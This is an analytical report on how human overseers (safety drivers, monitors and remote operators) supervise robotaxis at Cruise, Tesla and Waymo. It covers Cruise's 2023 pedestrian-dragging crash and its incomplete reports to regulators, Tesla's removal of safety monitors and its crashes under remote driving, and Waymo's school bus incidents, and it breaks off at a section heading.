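At about 9:29 p.m., a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

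The car then ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It had lost track of her just before the impact, so its software misclassified the crash as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull out of traffic after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of a labelling error in its map. The car set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped for good at 8.8 seconds, only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others and the software treated that as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone up to 100 feet, according to Luu's notes on the report.

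Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on. A safety driver could therefore well have prevented the dragging, though probably not the collision.

### What the remote staff saw

Immediately after the collision, the car sent a three-second, low-resolution clip with sound to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. A 14-second clip followed at 9:32 p.m., but Luu notes that it did not show the dragging. When Cruise interviewed the assistants eight and ten days later, one recalled the pedestrian being "flung onto hood of AV" and said you could see and hear the bumps. Another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

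It is unclear when remote assistance connected to the car. Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before the connection opened. But Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had discovered the movement in data from the first remote session. Either way, the assistants had very little time. The second movement lasted about seven seconds, in which someone would have had to notice the alert, make sense of a poor picture and stop the car.

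According to one sentence in Quinn Emanuel's report, Remote Assistance decided to classify the crash as a "minor collision". This is probably a mistake, since Exponent found that the software chose the response in under two seconds. If the sentence were right, a remote assistant would share the blame for the dragging.

Remote staff were more useful once the car had stopped. First responders told them several times to disable the car and keep it from moving while the woman was trapped. Contractors who supported the cars on the street arrived within 10 to 15 minutes. One of them took over 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. Cruise told him to bring his phone in rather than post the pictures to the usual chat channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. So at least one contractor had some idea that night that the car had dragged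 her, while executives were working on a press statement that did not mention the dragging.

### How often the cars needed help

The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* reported on November 3, 2023, that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The staffing figure must include many workers besides remote assistants, because Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Cruise also said the assistants gave the cars route-finding information and did not steer them.

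Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied on an online forum that the cars were "being remotely assisted" 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023). That is a share of time, while the newspaper's figure is a distance between events. According to Teslarati, Vogt also said that the newspaper had counted every session the cars opened, including many that the car resolved before a human looked. A spokesperson put the distance at four to five miles and said that cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it.

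These figures are compatible. A car averaging 10 mph takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2–4% of that is roughly 30 to 70 seconds per session. The figures also allow a rough estimate of workload. If an assistant has 20 cars and each needs help 4% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need it at once about 19% of the time. With 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, this falls to about 4%. Assistants could presumably cover for one another, but one street closure can stop several cars at once.

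None of this shows how many dangerous errors the assistants caught. A session count includes false alarms and sessions that no human looked at, and it leaves out every error that the car failed to detect. A fall in sessions could mean that the software had improved or that the car had become worse at detecting when it needed help.

### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Wood posted a message in Cruise's emergency chat channel about the car's second movement. That morning, 109 people attended one or both of two meetings, and by the end of them senior leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. At a later meeting to prepare for a call with NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes from the meeting.

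Cruise planned to play regulators a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Wood played it from his home computer, and the connection kept failing. NHTSA's staff did not see the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA's staff asked whether remote assistance and the car's sensors could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Wood said yes to both, although the sensors had detected her legs only briefly and the software had not tracked her.

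Cruise gave the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) a similar impression by telephone. In a declaration that the commission filed, an analyst recalled hearing that the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance" (CPUC, 2023). Mentioning remote assistance made it sound as if a human had been in control.

NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, did not receive it until October 13. Cruise had largely left its written crash reports for NHTSA to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a report of November 3, after GM pressed it to.

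### Dismissals, appointments and a supervised return

The changes came in this order:

- On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise could still test there with safety drivers.
- On October 27, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets. On November 2 it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision.
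- Vogt announced his resignation in a post dated November 20, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- On December 14, Cruise announced that it was cutting 24% of its jobs. It also pushed out nine executives, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). By late January, 11 employees with a direct or indirect part in the briefings had left, and Cruise had laid off some of the contractors who went to the scene.
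- In April 2024, Cruise sent cars back onto the roads in Phoenix with people driving them, to gather map data.
- In May, it began testing the automated system in Arizona with safety drivers, according to Fortune's *GM-owned robot taxis will be on the roads again* (2024). By then it had a new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, and Fortune (2024) described GM, previously in the back seat, as closely involved in the company's daily work.

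The job cuts made it harder to find out what the overseers had seen. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote assistants' accounts only after the December cuts. One assistant declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the firm never verified their accounts. It also could not interview four of the contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after Cruise had laid them off.

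### Changes for the people who watched the cars

The return of safety drivers was the largest change to human oversight, mainly because they had more time and authority to act. A remote assistant had at most seven seconds and could only advise the car. A safety driver who had braked for the falling woman would already have had a foot on the brake when the car tried to move off. Safety drivers also had better information, because they could feel a bump that an assistant had to infer from a three-second clip.

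Safety drivers' attention was probably less reliable than that of remote assistants. Remote assistants responded to requests, whereas safety drivers have to watch a car that rarely makes a serious error. Cruise counted the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At 100 miles a shift, that is one injury in more than 50,000 shifts. Research on rare signals suggests that drivers would struggle to stay ready for such an event, even with smaller errors to correct in between.

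There is no sign that the assistants lacked skill, and a more skilled assistant would have had the same seven seconds. The return of safety drivers made little difference to independence, because they, like the assistants, depended on Cruise or its contractors for work.

The recall may have done more to prevent a repeat than any of the organisational changes. If the update worked as Cruise said, the car would have stayed still without human intervention.

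### Changes for the people who reported to regulators

The people responsible for disclosure had far more time than the remote assistants, since Wood's message came almost seven hours before the NHTSA meeting. Cruise also had the information, but it did not reach everyone who needed it. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Cruise's lawyers also lacked skill, since they misunderstood a reporting form that explicitly asked for "post-crash details".

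Quinn Emanuel recommended a small regulatory team reporting directly to the chief executive. It also recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash report. It advised Cruise to interview remote assistants after a crash, and to make any investigators it added to its incident team employees rather than contractors, to ensure "proper oversight, training, and accountability". That last proposal is a reclassification with a plausible purpose, since an employee may more easily get an executive's attention. Cruise said it would act on all the recommendations.

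These reforms gave safety staff more authority over what Cruise reported, which is separate from authority over the cars. On October 3, engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it, and the cars kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks, until the DMV stopped them. Uber had at least moved its safety department out from under the teams that ran the tests. A chief safety officer at Cruise would have needed similar independence, and the power to ground the fleet, to affect that decision.

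### Fines and who paid them

The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported that Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024) reported that the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, and puts Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million.

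In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a further $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. For at least two years, it also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures, and meet the agency every quarter with GM present. The mileage reports had to identify the mode of operation, such as with or without a safety driver. Regulators could have used them to compare crash rates with and without a safety driver, which ordinary crash reports do not allow. A review of Cruise's older reports found four that needed more detail, so the October omissions were not entirely isolated.

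In November, Cruise accepted responsibility in a criminal case for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would not pursue the charge if Cruise paid $500,000, ran a safety compliance programme and kept to the terms for three years. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding in January that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm had said its review was unfinished, but its clients also had an obvious interest in that finding.

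The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. The New York Times reported that GM was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, so the fines equalled about eight hours of that spending. GM owned about 79% of Cruise and so bore most of the cost. Losing its permits and passengers cost Cruise far more.

The criminal charge named the company and no individual. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for ensuring that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The remote assistants had almost no control over the dragging and took almost none of the blame, so they don't fit Elish's moral crumple zone. The paralegal who filed the reports and Wood, who played the video, would have been easier to blame. Quinn Emanuel instead assigned responsibility to senior lawyers and government affairs staff, who had the authority to correct the record.

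### The end of the robotaxi programme

On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It planned to merge Cruise's technical teams with its own and concentrate on driver assistance. Cruise had not resumed driverless service, so its remote assistants never had to handle another serious crash under the new management, and its new safety officer never had to choose between grounding a commercial fleet and protecting an expansion plan. Cruise's first mileage report under the consent order was due about two weeks before GM's announcement, and the second would have been due the following February.

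## Tesla: safety monitors and remote operators in robotaxis, 2025 to 2026

Tesla moved or removed the human overseers in its robotaxis several times in 2025 and 2026, and no serious crash seems to have prompted any of the changes. When it launched the service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car. That September, Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat for trips that included highways. In January 2026 it took them out of a few cars, and by August they had apparently left the whole Austin fleet. Tesla kept the title "safety monitor" when the job changed from pressing a stop button to taking the wheel in an emergency, whereas Uber had changed the title and the job together.

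| When | Where the monitor sat | What the monitor could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Austin launch | Front passenger seat | Press a button to stop the car, ask remote staff for help |
| September 2025, trips with highway driving | Driver's seat | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| January 2026, a few cars | No monitor in the car | Nothing |
| August 2026, apparently all of Austin | No monitor in the car | Nothing |

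### What each seat allowed

Tesla's robotaxi service began with about ten Model Y cars in South Austin, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Safety monitors in the passenger seat kept a finger ready on a button that would stop the car, according to *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. They had no pedals and could at best reach across for the wheel. Electrek considered this only slightly less safe than having someone in the driver's seat, because the cars kept to slower streets.

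A stop button helps when the car needs to stop, as with a pedestrian ahead, but it is little use if the car needs to swerve or has already stopped in the middle of a junction. On a highway, stopping can itself be dangerous. With the braking that the NTSB assumed for Uber's Volvo, a car doing 65 mph would stop in about three seconds and 150 feet, leaving it stationary in a lane where the traffic behind was still doing 65. A monitor in the driver's seat can slow down gradually or steer onto the shoulder. Moving monitors there therefore gave them more authority. It also gave them more time, since they could correct a small error early without halting the trip. It did not make staying attentive any easier.

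### Why Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat

Tesla said it moved its safety monitors to the driver's seat as a precaution on highways, which it added to the service on September 1, 2025. Electrek suggested that Tesla wanted to avoid the requirements of Senate Bill 2807, a Texas law that took effect the same day. By Electrek's account, the law requires companies that run driverless cars in Texas to report safety data, give first responders a plan for dealing with the cars, show that a car can bring itself to a safe stop when something fails, and use systems that qualify as Level 4 or 5. Electrek argued that having a person in the driver's seat made Tesla's system Level 2 driver assistance again, so Tesla could keep operating without meeting these requirements.

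Electrek's claim conflates two questions. Moving the safety monitor to another seat can't lower the SAE level, which depends on the system's design. But whether a state's rules for driverless cars apply may well depend on whether a human driver is present, so Electrek could be right on that point.

But the law explains the date of the move better than it explains why the move applied only to trips with highway driving. The Verge reported in January 2026 that Austin's monitors still sat in the passenger seat. If Tesla had needed a human driver to stay outside the new rules, it would have needed one on every trip. Tesla also kept reporting its Austin crashes to NHTSA as automated driving system crashes, which NHTSA counts separately from Level 2 crashes. The highway explanation therefore seems more likely, though Tesla may have had both reasons. The matching dates would be even weaker evidence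 for the legal explanation if Texas gave companies time to comply before enforcing the law.

### Removing the monitors

Tesla began offering rides without monitors on January 22, 2026, in what its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that the monitors were there only because Tesla was "paranoid about safety", and had predicted that they would be gone by the end of 2025. The first rides without them began about three weeks after that. A date set in advance cannot reflect how often monitors still intervene. Tesla may have had reassuring intervention figures, but outsiders had no figures at all.

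Tesla still kept some watch over these first cars. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026) describes a rider's video in which a chase car seemed to be following the driverless one. A person in a chase car can see a mistake and call someone but can't brake the car in front, so this arrangement provided some information but almost no authority to intervene.

In June, Tesla announced service without monitors across the Austin area, according to RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*. The best evidence that Tesla then removed the monitors comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project that logs rides. All 170 Austin rides it recorded over two weeks in August, in 54 different cars, had no monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. The rides were not a random sample, because the tracker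 depends largely on which riders use it. A random sample of that size would have given 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of all rides had a monitor. The tracker's creator, Ethan McKanna, had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. Only a week earlier, the site had shown 28 driverless cars across six markets, and McKanna attributed part of the increase to better data. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* noted that riders on social media also reported rides without monitors.

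On September 3, Tesla added the Cybercab to its Austin service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening document of an audit, records that these cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. Tesla could quickly put a monitor back in the driver's seat of a Model Y, but it would first have to fit these Cybercabs with controls, as it has done with others. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts four crashes of Cybercabs with steering wheels, pedals and a human supervisor, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. Tesla therefore still used human supervisors in some cars, even in Austin, after it stopped putting them in its taxis there.

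### What the remote operators can do

In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked self-driving companies about their remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the truck company's staff could advise a truck but not drive it. In Tesla's letter of March 26, policy director Karen Steakley wrote that Tesla's operators could both advise and drive a vehicle.

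An operator can talk to a rider, unlock the doors, restart the system, change the destination, or move the car a short way forwards or backwards. They can also send the car guidance or change its path. They can take direct control only when everything else has failed and the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits it to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, however, Tesla wrote that the car must be stationary before direct control can begin. Direct control is meant to get a car out of an awkward spot without waiting for someone to come and fetch it.

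These limits mean that a remote operator can't replace a monitor in an emergency. If a car is about to hit a cyclist at 30 mph, it is traveling at fifteen times the maximum speed for a takeover. The operators also aren't watching for such errors. Tesla told Markey that they wait for requests in a queue and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. The request has to come from the car or from a rider.

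When the car doesn't detect its own mistake, only the passenger can raise the alarm. In August 2026 a passenger in Austin filmed a car creeping back and forth in front of a line of plastic posts and then driving through them. The Next Web reported that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, and that it was unclear whether a remote operator had approved the manoeuvre. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is three videos. If the allegation is true, a monitor in the driver's seat could have corrected the error every time, a monitor with only a stop button could have corrected it clumsily, and a remote operator would never have heard about it.

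Tesla's operators do better on several of the other conditions. As at Cruise, attention is less of a problem because operators answer requests. A typical shift has 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break. Operators must have held a US driving licence for at least three years. They train in a classroom and at the wheel, and a team lead must approve them before they handle live requests. They are rarely short of time when the car is standing still.

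The weak point of remote operation is the operator's limited information. An operator sees the street through cameras and a data link, and cannot feel the car climb a kerb. At 8 mph a car covers nearly 12 feet a second, so with a half-second delay it is about six feet further on than it looks. By the time Tesla replied to Markey, remote operators had already crashed two of its cars. Tesla did not tell him the actual delay, how often operators step in, which crashes had involved them, or how many cars each operator covers. It said that some of his questions touched on trade secrets.

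### Five crashes under remote driving

By November 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the other two.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed | Remote operator listed in the report's operator field |
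|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turned left, went up a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026, Austin | Hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | Hit a hidden tree stump while leaving a dead-end road | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Dallas | Touched a parked SUV while squeezing past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Austin | Hit a dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Yes |

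A remote takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report, so every takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, a point Electrek emphasises. Electrek also acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many takeovers there were.

The crash rates of remote operators and the software can be compared roughly. The three most recent operator crashes appear to be among the 24 that Tesla had reported by then for cars without monitors, or an eighth of the total. If operators drive only in rare cases and never above 10 mph, as Tesla told Markey, they must drive far less than an eighth of the miles, so their crash rate per mile is almost certainly much higher than the software's. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because operators take over at dead ends and narrow gaps where the software has already failed. The damage was slight. The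 first two crashes happened close to the 10 mph cap and the last three at 2 mph or less. Tesla may have told its operators to slow down, but five crashes are too few to tell.

In the first two, a monitor was in the car and had asked for the help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts that monitor behind the wheel both times. This is doubtful for July 2025, two months before Tesla moved anyone to the driver's seat, and uncertain for January 2026, when monitors in Austin still generally sat on the passenger side. Tesla's federal reports don't establish where the monitors sat. According to Electrek, all but the three that list a remote operator either leave the operator field blank or list someone in the vehicle.

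The monitor's seat matters because a monitor at the wheel could have braked before the car reached the fence, while one in the passenger seat had a button and perhaps a second or two to press it. In either seat, the monitor may have relied on the remote operator to see the fence, as people who share a monitoring task tend to do.

### The withheld crash narratives

For most of a year, Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions in all its crash reports as confidential business information, arguing that publication would harm it financially. It was the only company with an automated driving system to withhold them all, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla released all 17 descriptions in May 2026.

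Until then, outsiders could see details such as where a crash had happened, how fast the car was going and what it had hit, but they couldn't judge who was at fault or whether a monitor had tried to intervene. They also couldn't know that a remote operator had been driving in two of the crashes, because Tesla had not listed one in either report.

The narratives that Tesla had withheld for a year made it look better on the whole. They mostly cleared its software, though they also described two crashes that its own employees had caused. Most of the 17 crashes were rear-end collisions and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers. EVWire found that in several, a scooter, a bus or a pedicab had hit a stationary Tesla. The average speed across all the crashes was 5.9 mph.

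Tesla told NHTSA that its automated driving system was "verified engaged" in all five remote-driving crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Anyone who counts crashes from the reports' structured data alone could therefore still blame the software for mistakes that a human made.

### The crash record with and without monitors

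In February 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) described this as nearly four times the rate of human drivers. Electrek had calculated the figure by dividing an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes. The crash count was reliable because it came from Tesla's own reports, but the mileage was partly a guess. Tesla's cars had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, and the rest was extrapolated to mid-January (Fortune, 2026). Grzelewski presented all 800,000 as miles that Tesla had logged.

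Paid miles also exclude trips without a customer, but the crash count includes crashes on those trips, which makes the rate look worse than it was. Both of the early remote-driving crashes happened with no passenger aboard. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 crashes. If crashes happen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Electrek put Waymo's rate at one per 98,600 miles with nobody in the car, which is just inside that range.

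The comparison with human drivers is also flawed because the 14 crashes include those that other people caused and bumps at walking pace that an ordinary driver might never report. The figure therefore could not support the confident headlines about it, though this does not make Tesla's record good.

Crash reports also could not show how much the monitors improved safety, because they leave out the crashes that monitors prevented. That would have required Tesla to publish how often the monitors pressed the button.

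The later figures have the same problem. By November 24, 2026, Motorhead had counted 43 robotaxi crashes in federal data through September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor first appeared in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without monitors in late July and more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Motorhead puts the total through September at nearly two million.

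That comes to about one crash per 83,000 miles without monitors, compared with one per 57,000 miles with them. The monitors may still have been preventing crashes. The two mileage figures may not count the same kinds of trip, the gap could be chance with so few crashes, and Tesla kept changing its software. If the improvement was real and monitors had been catching half of all dangerous errors, the software's own error rate must have fallen by about two-thirds. If they had been catching nine in ten, it must have fallen by more than 90%. The crash record isn't enough to tell these cases apart from one in which the monitors caught nothing and the software improved by a smaller amount.

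The driverless cars' crash rate fell from about one per 42,000 miles (nine crashes in roughly the first 380,000 miles) to about one per 107,000 (15 in the next 1.6 million), although Motorhead concludes from the same numbers that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles. The driverless cars had a bad August mainly because they drove so much more.

The published severity ratings also need careful reading. The federal data list one September crash in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalisation. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later told Tesla they had sought medical care. Elluswamy assured investors that the first 380,000 miles had passed with "zero notable incidents", but Tesla has not defined "notable", and the federal data contain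 up to nine driverless crashes from that period.

### Who took the blame

The five remote-driving crashes were too minor to test how a court would divide responsibility. When an owner is at the wheel, a jury can split the fault between the driver and Tesla, as one did in the Benavides case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. In a robotaxi, the monitor and the remote operator are both Tesla employees, so it is harder for the company to blame someone else for their mistakes.

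In public, some of the blame has still gone to the operators. Lambert's headline describes them as repeatedly crashing the cars. Motorhead reads the narratives as showing that in at least four of the five crashes, the car had already stopped or could not continue on its own, and Tesla chose to have a person drive it out over a video link. This only partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because the operators controlled the steering and the speed. Nothing forced the Austin operator to take a kerb at 8 mph. The Houston operator, who hit a stump hidden in the grass, had less chance of avoiding the crash.

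## Waymo: remote staff who advise the car but are not its drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that its remote staff never drive its cars, whereas Tesla lets its remote operators drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo calls its staff remote assistance agents and classifies their work as advice. On January 12, 2026, one of them gave a wrong answer to a question from a car in Austin, and the car then drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Waymo does not appear to have renamed or reclassified the agents since, or to have announced any change in their duties. The case therefore tests an existing classification, namely whether "adviser" accurately describes someone whose answer can set a car moving.

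### How a car asks for help

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a letter to Senator Ed Markey on February 17, 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently carry on by itself.
2. Waymo's system gives the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question.
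3. The agent looks at what the car has sent and replies. Simple requests ask whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. In harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle.
4. Meanwhile the car keeps control and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases it finds its own answer before the agent replies.
5. If the agent's answer arrives first, the car checks it against current conditions and then uses, delays or rejects it.
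6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car.

The average request takes "a matter of seconds". Most of that must be the agent's thinking time, because the median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. To show that a car can overrule an agent, Waymo points to a video in which an agent proposes a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road is clear, the car follows the suggestion.

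Agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they cannot correct an error the car doesn't detect. The same is true of their counterparts at Cruise and Tesla. Waymo also doesn't rely on agents to prevent collisions. After a collision, an alert should reach an agent in about a tenth of a second, but Waymo designed the car to pull over even if no one confirms what happened. Cruise's car also pulled over after its collision, with a woman underneath it, so Waymo's design is safe only if the car can detect when it should stay where it is.

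Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Some of Waymo's cars are always parked or charging, so the number of active cars per agent must be lower than 43, but Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential, along with how often the cars send requests for help.

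Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much its remote agents can help. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only 106 seconds on each trip. The cars also drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour of an agent's time. If a reply takes 20 seconds, the agents could answer at most about one request every two miles. This staffing could provide anything from frequent help to very little, but it is clearly too small for people to be secretly supervising every journey.

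About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo runs the Philippine operation through outside vendors, which its own staff supervise. Agents there need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and they are trained in local road rules. The most senior agents, all in the United States, form an Event Response Team that deals with collisions, talks to police and riders, collects data for regulators and arranges towing.

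As at Cruise and Tesla, remote staff should have less trouble staying attentive than a safety driver would. Waymo's agents also cannot bring personal devices onto the operations floor, and they can log out when they are tired. They typically work nine-hour shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m.

Independence is harder to judge. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. Agents therefore have reason to be careful but also to work quickly. Waymo has not published its targets, which presumably determine whether an agent looking at an unclear picture puts care or speed first.

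### The school bus recall

By January 2026 Waymo had been having trouble with school buses for months. Texas law, like similar laws in other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In 2025 a Waymo car with no safety driver stopped for a bus in Georgia and then drove around the front of it. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025), which opened a federal investigation that October, records that the car passed close to students getting off and then went past the extended stop arm.

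Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on December 10. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, Waymo rolled out software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It updated the cars between November 5 and 17, so all 3,067 already had the update when Waymo formally recalled them.

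Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts this account. He writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the incidents the car never visibly stopped or even slowed, so it can't have stopped correctly and then changed course. If he is right, the recall dealt with only one of several causes.

The city's school district, Austin ISD, was also unconvinced. It complained of five violations after November 5, when Waymo had written to reassure it about the new software. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars may not yet have had the update, which took until November 17 to roll out. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while school buses run. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*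 (2025).

Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars but, as far as he knew, had not. A person behind the wheel would have seen the bus directly and had a brake pedal. Human oversight would have been easy in this case because the driver would have known which hours and which vehicles to worry about.

### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

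At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

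Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, apparently five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

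In January the car stopped and a person gave it wrong information, whereas in the autumn failure covered by the recall, by Waymo's account, the software had wrongly decided to move. The recall may have made cars more likely to wait and query the remote agents. If so, it would have moved some errors from the software to the agents without removing them, but there is no public evidence either way.

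It is also unknown why the agent answered "No". Time was probably not the main problem, since the car was standing still and could have waited. The picture may have been poor, or the flashing lights may have looked dark when the agent checked. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) mentions that Waymo was working with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, which suggests that both thought visibility might matter. The agent may have seen other cars passing and assumed that the bus was not loading, or may have been careless. The missing condition could therefore have been information, skill or attention, and each would need a different remedy.

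That article's headline is wrong because the NTSB had not determined that human error was the cause. It had reported the agent's answer and written that it was still investigating. Its final report could look at the wording of the prompt, the video quality, the agent's training and the software's reliance on a single answer.

The agent took the blame in that headline, but not legally. Nobody has publicly named the agent, and the penalties for passing school buses have gone to Waymo. Atlanta police, for example, mailed the company six notices, each with a $1,000 fine (AJC, 2025). So the agent only slightly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Whether the agent had enough control to deserve the blame depends largely on what was on the screen.

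### When advice sets the car moving

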